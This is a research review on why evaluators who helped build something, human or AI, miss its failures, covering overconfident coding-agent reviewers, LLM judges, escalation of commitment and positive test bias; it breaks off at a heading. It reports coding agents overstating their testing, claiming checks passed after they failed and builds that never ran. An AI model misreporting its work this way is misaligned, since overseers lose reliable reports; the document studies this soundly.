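# Why evaluators involved in building an AI system miss its failures

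## Involved evaluators, missed failures and how both are measured

People and AI systems often judge things they helped make less well than outsiders do. Accountants, software testers and the doctors who run clinical trials have long had rules about judging one's own work. The problem now also arises in artificial intelligence, where the same model often writes a program and then decides whether it is good enough to use, and where the companies that train AI systems do much of the testing of their own systems.

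Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe an AI coding agent's attempt to make the search in Open Library, an online book catalogue, return one more identifier for each book. The agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code) that added the identifier to the list of fields the search fetches. A second agent, running on the same model, reviewed the patch, noted that it matched the treatment of other identifiers, and put its chance of being correct at 85%. The patch failed the tests because another part of the program, which assembles the final response, still left the identifier out. The model could detect this fault, since another reviewer running on it, told to hunt for problems, found the omission and gave the patch a 25% chance of being correct.

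The average predictions were also too high. Kaddour and colleagues ran three leading models of early 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming jobs from real software projects with tests hidden from the agent. Reviewers running on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate for the patches, but 35% succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%.

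### Who counts as involved

An *artifact* is the thing being judged: a plan, a code change, a document or a trained AI system. A *builder* is a person or model that helped plan or make the artifact. An *involved evaluator* is an evaluator who is also a builder, or who took part in decisions about the artifact. A manager who approved a project and later reviews its progress is involved, even if she wrote none of it.

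The phrase "took part" needs explaining when it is applied to a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes answers, code or reviews by repeating this prediction. A conversation with it consists of user turns, which hold requests and material, and assistant turns, which hold what the model wrote. The model works from the text in its context window, which has a maximum length, and has no access to any part of a conversation outside that window. An agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, change them and run programs.

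A model can therefore be involved in two ways. It can judge its patch in the conversation where it wrote it, with its earlier turns still in the context window, or in a fresh session that contains the patch but not the exchange that produced it. The Open Library reviewer worked in a fresh session. It had the same training as the writer, and probably the same blind spots, but no record of having written the patch. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly and found that models judge work more leniently in the conversation that produced it.

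An *LLM judge* is a large language model used as a reviewer to score or compare outputs. It receives the outputs, instructions and usually a scale. Researchers like LLM judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, but they seldom validate the judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

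Involvement differs from a financial conflict of interest. The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) lists them as separate threats. A "self-interest threat" arises when a financial or other interest may sway an accountant's judgement. A "self-review threat" arises when an accountant relies on earlier work and may fail to evaluate it properly, even if a colleague in the same firm did that work. Either can occur without the other, as when a volunteer checks her own code or an outside consultant owns shares in a company. Language models are a useful test case because they have no financial interest, so any leniency they show towards their own work must have another source.

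### What counts as a failure

The *miss rate* is the share of real failures that an evaluator does not report. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, reviewers given the ordinary instructions rated 72% of the failing patches at least 70% likely to succeed. If that rating is enough for approval, the miss rate is 72%.

An evaluator who rejects everything misses no failures, so a miss rate should be reported alongside the rate at which the evaluator rejects acceptable work. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for reviewers of patches. On one set of tasks, GPT-4.1 with an organised but unchecked summary of the evidence caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones.

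A high miss rate also doesn't show that involvement caused the misses. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review each other's patches on a smaller sample, GPT was more confident about its own patches than about Gemini's, but Gemini was also more confident about GPT's patches than about its own. Every pairing of reviewer and patch writer showed overconfidence. To isolate the effect of involvement, a study has to have an involved and an uninvolved evaluator judge the same artifacts, then compare both sets of judgments with the truth.

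The truth is the hard part. Researchers have four main ways of establishing which artifacts are faulty, and each distorts the count somewhat.

Researchers can plant errors so that they know exactly what there is to find. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, put 150 errors into a set of 30 code samples, technical documents and presentation scripts. Guo and colleagues deleted one necessary piece from each of 34 correct patches. But the builder did not make these errors, so they may not be the kind the builder tends to miss, and a study that uses them may understate how much involvement impairs evaluation.

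For software, researchers can run a test suite, a set of small programs that exercise the code and check the results. Someone other than the builder should write it. Guo and colleagues give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. One of its database queries was supposed to accept only True and False. The agent added a check for those two values and wrote its own test. But the programming language Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the query still accepted 1 and the official test failed.

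Official tests also miss failures. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used stronger tests to reject 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same type. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an adversarial auditor to write new tests that a patch would fail and the reference solution would pass, and overturned 26.8% of passing patches. If an evaluator had approved one of those patches, scoring against the original tests would have counted the mistake as a correct decision.

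Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, some because the tests miss incomplete fixes and others because they reject correct ones. The overconfidence figures above come from this benchmark. Even if 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the tests had rejected a correct patch in every one, the true success rates would rise only to 65%, 52% and 57%. The forecasts of 73%, 77% and 61% would still be too high, though only slightly in Claude's case.

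Later outcomes are the more natural standard for plans and trained AI systems. For example, a project may run out of money, or a released system may do what its makers said it would not do. But outcomes arrive late and exist only for work that somebody approved, so nobody learns whether a rejected plan would have succeeded.

The remaining option is to ask other judges. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. After adjusting for noise, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The noise was considerable, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged.

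A panel of LLM judges is cheaper, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that adding judges to a majority vote helps little because the judges tend to be wrong about the same items. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report an average accuracy of 96.5% for LLM judges that mark answers against a known solution. However, they took most of the labels they counted as correct from near-unanimous agreement among the judges they were testing, so part of that figure reflects how often the judges agree with each other rather than how accurate they are.

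Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that agents confidently praise their own work even when a human would find it plainly mediocre, and that the problem is worst for subjective tasks such as design. Such tasks have no agreed standard to check an agent's rating against, so if the report is right, self-praise is hardest to measure on the tasks where it is strongest.

### Leniency and discrimination

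An involved evaluator can err through leniency or poor discrimination, which produce the same misses but need different fixes. *Leniency* is a uniform upward shift in an evaluator's scores. *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate faulty work from sound work.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible pass mark. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen sound item scores above a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A perfect evaluator reaches 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Medical researchers also use AUROC to compare diagnostic tests, and *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* notes that its main advantage is that it does not depend on any particular cut-off.

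In a hypothetical set of eight items with a pass mark of 6, the four faulty items score 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the four sound ones score 6, 7, 8 and 9.

| Evaluator | Faulty items | Sound items | Faulty items that pass at 6 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds 2 to every score | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Adds 3 to faulty items only | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 0.72 |

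The evaluator who adds 2 to every score passes two faulty items, a miss rate of 50%. Every sound item still scores above every faulty one, so raising the pass mark to 8 removes the misses without rejecting any sound items.

The evaluator who adds 3 to the faulty items loses information about which items are sound. Of the 16 possible pairs of a sound and a faulty item, the sound item scores higher in 10, ties in 3 and scores lower in 3. Counting each tie as half gives (10 + 1.5) / 16, or about 0.72. Changing the pass mark can't restore the separation, because a mark of 6 passes three faulty items, a mark of 9 fails three sound ones, and the marks in between also give three mistakes each.

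The reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro experiment were far too optimistic, and they were also barely better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones, with AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. Correcting for their optimism would have made the average forecast match the actual success rate, but it would not have shown which patches to distrust.

Instructing the models to look for bugs lowered GPT's confidence by 12 points on failing patches and 11 on passing ones, which amounts to a stricter standard for both. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on passing ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The instruction seems to have made these two better at telling failing patches from passing ones, although the samples were too small to be sure.

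Leniency alone is a weak sign of involvement, because many other things affect it. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiments, the choice of model shifted the share of a judge's errors that were wrongful approvals by up to 56 percentage points, while accuracy stayed similar. Leniency is also not always harmful. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models check mathematical solutions after each model had audited and repaired a different solution. False alarms on correct solutions fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. When the researchers added faulty solutions, they found that the models had become more reluctant to flag anything, with no detectable improvement in telling correct solutions from faulty ones. The shift still did some good, because the models had been too strict. The researchers checked 50 of one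 model's earlier objections to correct solutions and found that 41 were simply wrong.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that two models with identical AUROCs can have very different thresholds and so need different corrections. Studies of involved evaluators should report both AUROC and threshold, but many report only an average score.

### Why involvement hurts, and why it can help

Several separate causes can raise an involved evaluator's miss rate. People who chose a course of action tend to defend it, and some put more into it as it fails, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment. Builders leave out test cases that never occurred to them when they built the system. LLM judges can show self-preference, rating their own text higher than its quality warrants. They can also show self-attribution bias, rating an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as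 their own earlier turn. An evaluator with the same training or background as the builder may make correlated errors, the same mistakes on the same items, even without any loyalty to the work. A remedy for one cause can leave another in place. For example, a fresh session removes the earlier conversation, but the evaluator still shares the builder's training.

Builders also know things that an outsider doesn't, such as which requirement was ambiguous and which case went untested because time ran out. Little of this is visible in the finished artifact. Guo and colleagues found that coding agents' own reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had planted. On a different set of tasks, a small model that saw only the patches accepted all nine that had a real omission. The main argument against strict independence is that an organisation loses this information when it excludes builders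 from evaluation.

However, an evaluator who knows about a weak point may not report it. *AgentLens* (2026) examined coding agents and found unverifiable or overstated claims of testing in 13 of 32 reviews. Some agents said checks had passed after they had explicitly failed, and others reported a successful build without having run one.

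## People defend decisions they made themselves

Barry Staw, an American organisational psychologist, first described escalation of commitment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He found that people put more money into a failing choice if they had made it themselves than if they had inherited it. Escalation may not explain why builders miss failures, because Staw measured how much money people invested, and someone can invest in a project while seeing its faults clearly. Researchers who repeated his experiment with larger samples also found only part of his result, or none of it.

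### Staw's experiment

Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to act as a financial officer of a fictional company with falling profits. The company had two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. First, one division received $10 million. Participants then saw five years of financial results and split another $20 million between the divisions however they liked. Staw recorded how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first sum.

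He had some participants make the first decision themselves and had others read that another financial officer had made it. He then showed them results in which either the funded division had recovered while the other kept declining, or the opposite.

Participants who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it the most new money, $13.07 million on average. Those whose chosen division did well gave it $9.18 million. Participants who had inherited the decision gave the funded division $9.43 million after bad results and $8.35 million after good ones.

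Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Responsibility for the first decision had a moderate effect of 0.49, and bad results had an effect of 0.55. Responsibility made a much bigger difference after bad results than after good ones.

Nobody can say how much money the failing division should have received. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) explains that researchers therefore use people who did not make the first decision as the benchmark, assuming they are more or less impartial. The experiment shows that the two groups differ, but not that the people without responsibility for the first decision were right.

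### Proposed causes

Staw explained this as self-justification. People responsible for a failed decision want to believe it was sound, and investing more lets them keep treating it as sound. This need arises only when things go wrong, so responsibility should matter more after bad results than after good ones.

Prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses, leads to the same prediction. People take larger risks when trying to escape a loss. Someone who made the first decision sees the bad results as a loss, while a newcomer doesn't.

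Sunk costs are money, time or effort that no later decision can recover. They shouldn't affect what to do next, but people often carry on because they have already spent so much. Sunk costs can't explain Staw's gap on their own, because the company had already spent the same $10 million whoever made the decision. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of escalation in language models, also lists how close a project seems to completion as a proposed cause.

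A simpler possibility is that people still prefer the option they first chose. Someone who picks the consumer division presumably thinks it is the better one, and five bad years may not fully change their mind. Someone who inherits the decision might well have picked the other division. Schultze and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had made the first choice preferred that option, while people who had not made it showed no systematic preference. If this is the cause, people who made the first choice should also invest more in it than those who inherited it when the results are good.

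People might also look for evidence that supports their choice and avoid evidence that doesn't. Many authors treated this as established because of a 1987 study by Conlon and Parks, which had only 12 participants in each condition.

Finally, persistence may be good for a person's reputation. *Staying the Course*, by Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, reports experiments in which observers saw people who escalated their commitment as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. An engineer who drops a design at the first bad result might lose standing even if that was the right decision.

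### How well the finding replicates

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, combined earlier studies of what drives escalation. Pooling studies evens out chance differences between small samples, but if researchers tend not to publish experiments that found no effect, the pooled effect will be too large. Large direct replications are a better test of whether Staw's result holds.

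*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) lists earlier studies with conflicting results. One found escalation in simulated management decisions, another did not find it in marketing decisions, and a third found it in German participants but not in Chinese ones.

Their own replication gave Staw's scenario, in Polish, to 365 participants. That was enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26, about half the size of Staw's. The researchers found no sign that responsibility mattered. People gave more money to the division that was doing well, whether or not they had chosen it. Skill with numbers and a habit of reflective thinking made no difference either.

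This null result warrants some caution. Staw had asked the participants who made the first decision to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues left that step out because writing reasons down might also improve people's memory of the information, but if self-justification drives escalation, leaving it out may have weakened the effect. The survey also had no attention checks, so the researchers removed people who finished very quickly or very slowly. Careless answering probably doesn't explain the result, since only 11% of participants split the money equally and removing them changed almost nothing.

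Dhanda and colleagues ran a closer replication with 400 participants from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They preregistered it, publishing their plan in advance. Responsibility raised investment, with an effect of 0.41, close to Staw's 0.49. But unlike in Staw's study, participants gave more to a division that had done well (an effect of 0.53), and the effect of responsibility didn't depend on how the division had done.

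| Average given to the division funded first, in $ million | Participant chose it | Participant inherited it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw, after bad results | 13.07 | 9.43 | 3.64 |
| Staw, after good results | 9.18 | 8.35 | 0.83 |
| Dhanda and colleagues, after bad results | 8.41 | 6.99 | 1.42 |
| Dhanda and colleagues, after good results | 11.49 | 9.02 | 2.47 |

In the replication, participants who had chosen a failing division gave it $8.41 million of the new $20 million and the rest to its rival, so they didn't escalate in the everyday sense. They gave it more than participants who had inherited the decision did, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. Judging by the paper's other figures, that difference is too small to pass the corrected test that Dhanda and colleagues used to compare pairs of groups.

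Self-justification predicts a larger gap after bad results than after good ones. The gap was larger after good results, although the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. A lasting preference for the chosen option fits this pattern better than self-justification does.

The replication also suggests that responsibility mainly makes people more lenient, rather than less able to tell good results from bad. Participants who had made the first decision gave $3.08 million less after bad results than after good ones, while those who had inherited it gave $2.03 million less. So the people with a stake in the decision responded to bad news at least as strongly as the others, but from a higher starting point. In Staw's data, they had given more after bad results than after good ones.

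The same project included a second test of responsibility. In 2007, Wong and Kwong described a bet on whether a bus would arrive soon and reported that people were more willing to continue the bet if they had started it themselves than if a friend had passed it on to them. The original effect was large (0.81). Dhanda and colleagues found no effect of responsibility among 568 participants.

Schultze and colleagues found more support in Germany, where they ran four experiments with a version of Staw's task. In three of them, people who had made the first decision invested more after bad results than people who had not. The effect sizes were roughly 0.3, 0.65 and 0.55. These three experiments had no condition with good results, so they can't show whether failure made people more defensive or whether people favoured their choice throughout. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's public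 record of replications lists a mixed outcome for a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, who also examined whether handing the decision to a new person helps.

The evidence supports a moderate tendency for people to favour their own choices, though not in every sample. Neither of the two large direct replications confirmed the claim that people support their choice most strongly when it fails.

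### Judging a person one selected

Studies of performance ratings are closer to evaluation because participants give an opinion as well as spending money. Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman ran the first well-known one in 1982, with 298 participants. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes the experiment. Participants played a vice president of a retail company. One group chose which of three candidates to promote to store manager, while a control group learned that a predecessor had made the choice. Both groups then saw the same figures suggesting that the new manager was doing badly.

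Given the same evidence, the participants who had chosen the manager recommended larger pay rises, saw more potential for further promotion, and forecast higher sales and profits. The forecasts matter most here because they are claims about what will happen, whereas the pay rises might express loyalty.

The comparison can't show whether people who had promoted the manager were too kind or people who had inherited the manager were too harsh. Schoorman tried to separate these possibilities in 1988 by studying supervisors in a large public organisation who rated their real employees. Supervisors gave higher ratings to employees whose hiring they had supported than to employees they had played no part in hiring. They gave lower ratings to those whose hiring they had opposed, although this effect was weaker.

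This evidence comes from real workplaces, which makes it more relevant but harder to interpret. A supervisor who supported a candidate may have been right about that person, in which case the high rating is accurate. Schoorman had no independent measure of the employees' performance.

In a laboratory study, *Bias in Performance Ratings*, Slaughter and Greguras (2008) had 210 participants each choose one of two candidates for a sales job. In a later session, each participant rated the person they had chosen, the person they had rejected, or a third person whose application they had never seen. Participants rated the chosen person too high relative to the others but did not mark down the rejected person, which suggests that people favour their own choice without being hostile to the alternative.

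Angelovski and colleagues added ratings from three outside experts as a standard for measuring managers' bias. Participants who played employees read a two-page business case and answered two questions about it. The experts rated the answers, as did participants who played managers. Each manager rated one employee they had recommended hiring, one they had declined to recommend but received anyway, and one who had been there from the start. The researchers measured bias as the difference between a manager's rating and the experts' rating.

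Managers' hiring decisions affected their ratings in all four versions of the experiment. In some versions, managers had a financial incentive or had done the employees' task themselves, which made them stricter with both the people they had recommended and those they had not. The bias therefore shifted from overrating the people they had recommended towards underrating the others, but it remained. The same could happen in an organisation that responds to lenient reviews by demanding strictness.

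Two other results from this experiment are relevant to technical work. Managers who did better at the task themselves were more biased, perhaps because they were more confident in their original choice. In three of the four versions, the employee who had been there from the start favoured the colleague the manager had recommended and marked down the one the manager had not recommended. These employees had made no hiring decision, but knowing the manager's preference was enough to influence them, so their ratings couldn't correct the manager's.

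### Overlooking bad news or discounting it

An involved evaluator could judge a system generously because they never looked at the unfavourable evidence, or because they looked at it and gave it too little weight. Requiring evaluators to read every bug report solves the first problem but does little about the second.

Schultze and colleagues tested whether people avoid unfavourable evidence. In their first experiment, 269 students worked through a version of the Conlon and Parks study. Among those who had chosen a failing division and could request more information, 39% asked for an expert opinion that supported the original decision, compared with 46% in the other groups. If anything, the students who had chosen the failing division were slightly more interested in criticism.

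The second experiment gave people stronger reasons to protect themselves. Students who had made the first decision were told that their photograph and a description of their decisions would appear in a presentation at a scientific conference. Participants could then read up to six of twelve expert reports, half recommending more investment in the failing division and half advising against it. They chose the two kinds about equally often, whether or not they had made the first decision. A third experiment, with a different set of reports, had the same result.

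In the third experiment, 164 participants also rated each report they had read from 0 to 10 for credibility, relevance and the competence of its author. The researchers compared these scores with those of a separate group that had no investment decision to make. Participants who had inherited the decision rated the reports much as this neutral group did. Those who had made it themselves shifted their ratings by an average of 0.4 points in favour of further investment, by rating supportive reports higher, critical reports lower, or both. The effect size for the difference between those who had made the decision and those who had inherited it was about *d* = 0.4.

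A fourth experiment, with 204 participants, found a gap of similar size, but this time the people who had made the decision were close to neutral and those who had inherited it leaned towards withdrawing the money. Schultze and colleagues point out that their neutral group had slightly preferred the critical reports from the start, and that adjusting for this brings the result into line with the third experiment. They may be right, but the unadjusted figures could also mean that newcomers were too harsh.

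In the fourth experiment, the bias was also much smaller than the effect of real quality. The researchers wrote a strong and a weak version of each report. Strong versions scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than weak ones, whereas responsibility for the decision shifted ratings by about 0.5 points. As far as the experiment could detect, responsibility had a similar effect on strong and weak reports. People who had made the decision could still tell a good argument from a bad one, but they gave some extra credit to reports that supported their decision.

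This shift in ratings statistically accounted for about a third of the extra money people invested in their own choice. The rest must have come from something else, such as an existing preference for the division.

Kramer and Maas (2020), in *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation*, reached a similar conclusion by tracking people's eyes. Participants recommended for or against promoting an employee, then read a report on the employee's performance. Those who had recommended the promotion gave higher ratings. But both groups spent the same share of their time looking at the favourable figures, and people who looked at those figures more did not give higher ratings.

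So the bias seems to enter when people interpret evidence, after they have found and read it. That would make it hard for people to notice in themselves. They can check whether they have read both sides, and these experiments suggest they would pass. It is much harder to know whether they would have found a critical report more convincing if someone else had made the decision.

### An engineer judging a design they chose

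None of these experiments had engineers look for known faults in a system, so applying them to engineering takes some extrapolation. The nearest estimate is that choosing a design makes an engineer's verdict more favourable by about 0.4 standard deviations. The true average may be smaller, because Białek and colleagues found no effect in a sample that should have been large enough to detect one of that size.

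A moderate upward shift in reviewers' scores can produce many extra misses. Suppose that scores for faulty designs follow a bell curve, and that an uninvolved reviewer would pass 20% of those designs. If an involved reviewer's scores are 0.4 standard deviations higher and the pass mark stays the same, they would pass about 33%.

If the shift is pure leniency, a stricter pass mark would remove those extra misses. The investment replication and the fourth experiment by Schultze and colleagues both suggest that the shift is pure leniency, but neither measured discrimination directly. A stricter mark is also hard to set for a single engineer, because the shift is an average over many people, some of whom may not show it.

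The most likely failure is that the engineer reads a report of a fault and finds it unconvincing. They might decide that the test was unrealistic or that the tester didn't understand the design. Sometimes they will be right, since they know the design better than the tester does. But they would probably be less critical of a report that the design works. Asking someone else to judge how serious each reported fault is would address this more directly than asking the engineer to read more reports.

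The cause also affects what an organisation should do. If engineers defend a design because they fear blame, a manager can help by making it safe to admit mistakes. But that won't change their verdict if they still believe the design is better, and this explanation fits the 2025 replication more closely. A manager also can't assume that the engineers' teammates are neutral, because the employees in the hiring experiment adopted a preference that wasn't originally theirs.

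In all of these experiments, the researchers gave participants the negative evidence, either disappointing accounts or a list of critical reports, and participants only had to decide what to make of it. An engineer often has to produce the evidence by deciding what to test, and being willing to read criticism doesn't help find a fault that nobody has thought to look for.

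## Builders test what they expect to work

A builder who misunderstands what a program should do will probably repeat the misunderstanding when testing it. The tests then pass and the fault remains, even if the builder tested carefully and wanted to find mistakes.

### Proofreading one's own writing

Many writers say they overlook their own typing errors because they see what they meant to write. Experiments support this only in part.

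In an experiment from the early 1990s, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later they proofread their own essay, an unfamiliar essay by another student, or another student's essay after studying a correct copy of it. The errors were slips such as "student like" for "student life". Students found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others. But they found more errors in other students' essays when they had studied the correct copy first, so familiarity helped when someone else had written the text.

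The researchers repeated the experiment with a two-week gap. They concluded that the disadvantage probably came from extreme familiarity with the essay rather than from having written it. Perhaps some familiarity helps a reader notice a wrong word, but a great deal lets the reader skim past it.

Other results are mixed. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* describes some experiments in which reading a passage beforehand made proofreading faster and more accurate, and one in which it made people miss more errors. The effect may depend on how people got to know the text. Those who had typed out a passage became better at noticing misspellings in it, but those who had used its information to write their own essay did not.

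In one experiment on collaborative writing, participants proofread their own passages better than somebody else's. A computer had replaced small words in each passage with other real words, which a spell-checker would accept. The results supported the idea that errors the writer didn't make stand out in a text the reader knows well.

In that experiment, a computer introduced the errors, so they conflicted with what the writers knew they had meant to write. A programmer who misread a requirement has no correct version in mind to compare the program with. Proofreading experiments therefore probably understate the problem for designs and programs, where the mistake may lie in what the builder meant to do.

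### Programmers and the "happy path"

People testing a program tend to choose inputs they expect to confirm that it works, a habit psychologists call a positive test strategy. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) found substantial evidence of this habit in two experiments, though more expert testers relied on it less.

Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, had testers think aloud as they worked. The testers got their ideas about what to test largely from the specification, the written description of what the program should do. If a specification mentions only that a phone number field accepts digits, a tester will try digits but may forget to try the plus sign at the start of an international number.

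An experiment in Oulu, Finland, measured how one-sided such testing is. Forty-two master's students designed tests for a music app that also plans trips to concerts. The researchers had a list of 18 possible tests of behaviour the specification described and 50 of behaviour it left open. Every student wrote a larger share of the 18 than of the 50.

Students given 30 minutes were no more one-sided than those given 60. However, *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combined the Oulu data with three replications and found that time pressure made the bias worse.

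The Oulu students hadn't built the app, so an outsider can test in this one-sided way too. They also never ran their tests, so we can't tell from the experiment how many faults they would have missed. Other evidence suggests the number could be large. In a university course on data structures, students' tests exercised on average 95.4% of the branches in the code (the alternative routes a program can take at each decision) but detected only 13.6% of the bugs in the class's programs. Almost all the students had tested only the "happy path", the case in which nothing unusual happens.

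In *The Significance of Positive Verification in Unit Test Assessment* (2019), Buffardi and Valdivia studied software engineering students who wrote both a program and its tests, and ran each student's tests on the other students' programs. In a quiz where everyone tried to write a correct program, the average student's tests failed 82% of the faulty programs but passed only 62% of the correct ones.

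Across the quiz and an earlier exercise, students whose tests separated correct from faulty programs wrote programs that passed 94% of the instructor's checks on average, compared with 77% for students whose tests passed nearly every program and 73% for students whose tests failed nearly every program. Buffardi and Valdivia also cite an experiment by Goldwasser, in which tests by students with correct programs exposed 87% of flawed programs, while tests by students with incorrect programs exposed 63%.

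Weak programmers may simply be weak testers, which would produce the same pattern without any shared assumption. The tests ran on other people's programs, so these figures can't show whether students were especially likely to miss their own mistakes. But a test that fails a correct program is usually based on a wrong idea of what the program should do. If the student who wrote the test built the same idea into their own program, that program would pass.

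### A misread requirement that passes its own test

Suppose an online shop gives members 10% off and charges $5 for delivery unless the customer pays more than $50 for the goods. The programmer misreads the delivery rule and applies the $50 threshold to the price before the discount.

| Price before discount | Correct total | Program's total | Total the programmer works out for the test | Result of the test |
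|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $41.00 | $41.00 | $41.00 | Pass |
| $54 | $53.60 | $48.60 | $48.60 | Pass |
| $60 | $54.00 | $54.00 | $54.00 | Pass |

The two readings of the rule give different totals only for prices between $50 and about $55.50. A programmer who tests only $40 and $60 will run every line of the program without detecting the fault.

Choosing inputs more carefully may not help. A programmer who does try $54 will work out the expected total from the same misreading, and the program will pass again. If a colleague later corrects the program, that test will fail, and the colleague may conclude the correction was wrong.

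A stricter pass mark can't catch this fault, because the program already passes every test. The previous section's experiments suggested that people who favour their own decisions are mainly too lenient. A misreading shared by the program and its tests instead makes the tests worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones. With the $54 test included, this set of tests passes the faulty program and fails a correct one.

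### Language models that write both code and tests

Coding agents often write a program and its tests in the same session, so the problem arises for them too. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models' solutions to programming problems passed the models' own tests more often than they passed reference tests, by as much as 40%. For some problems that a model had failed to solve at all, its program still passed every test the model had written. The tests did catch some of the models' errors.

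The paper attributes the gap partly to missing edge cases, which are unusual inputs at the limits of what a program must handle. But the gap shrank to at most 5% in a version where the model generated random inputs and a known correct solution supplied the expected outputs. This suggests that wrong expected answers, like the $48.60 total above, did more harm than missing inputs. The comparison is imperfect because both figures are maximums and the inputs also differed.

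*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests written by language models. Of these, 28 checked for behaviour nobody had requested, and another 15 reflected a misunderstanding of what the function was supposed to do. When such a test fails a correct program written by someone else, the failure gives people a reason to investigate. If the same model also writes the program and repeats the mistake there, the test passes and people have no such reason.

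Testers can miss a bug just because they have seen the faulty code, even if they didn't write it. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gave models either a faulty program or its corrected version and had them write tests. Models that saw the faulty program wrote many more tests that treated the bug as correct behaviour. Only 2.98% of their tests exposed the bug, meaning they failed on the faulty program and passed on the corrected one.

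That percentage would be fairly low for any tester, because many tests of a program never touch a particular bug. The comparison between programs is more informative. The models wrote more tests that exposed the bug when they worked from the corrected program than when they worked from the buggy one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, tended to write more tests in which the buggy behavior counted as correct. They may have followed the code more faithfully, which is a disadvantage when the code is wrong.

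An outside tester who reads the code first can pick up the builder's assumption from it. Writing the tests from the requirement avoids this, which is one reason to agree on pass criteria before building starts. It doesn't help if the builder and the tester misread a badly worded requirement in the same way.

### New methods do best in their authors' papers

Researchers who invent a new data analysis method usually test it themselves. They choose the data, the rival methods and the measure of success. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* reports a survey of papers that introduced new methods. In those papers, researchers often reported that their method was better than existing ones and never that it was worse.

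This could simply be progress. To find out, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, studied methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places on human DNA. They looked for pairs of methods that researchers had compared at least twice, first in the paper introducing the newer one and then in a later paper by people who had developed neither.

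| Share of comparisons in which the newer method ranked higher | Paper introducing it | Later papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper's overall ranking | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| Each separate analysis within the papers | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

Ties count as half. The newer methods still won more than half of the later comparisons, so there was progress, but less than their authors' papers suggested. The drop in the second row is smaller because authors did report individual analyses in which their method lost.

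Buchka and colleagues list several ways in which honest authors could produce such a gap. They may test on the kinds of data they know best. They may also look for a bug when their own method gives a poor result, but accept a rival's poor result without checking. Each correction is legitimate, but the comparison is unfair because only their own method gets corrected.

The figures are rough. The person who extracted them knew which papers had introduced a method and expected their results to be optimistic. He recorded only which method performed better, so a narrow win counted as much as a large one. Because the same methods and papers appear in many comparisons, Buchka and colleagues could not calculate margins of error.

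### Testing methods on each other's data

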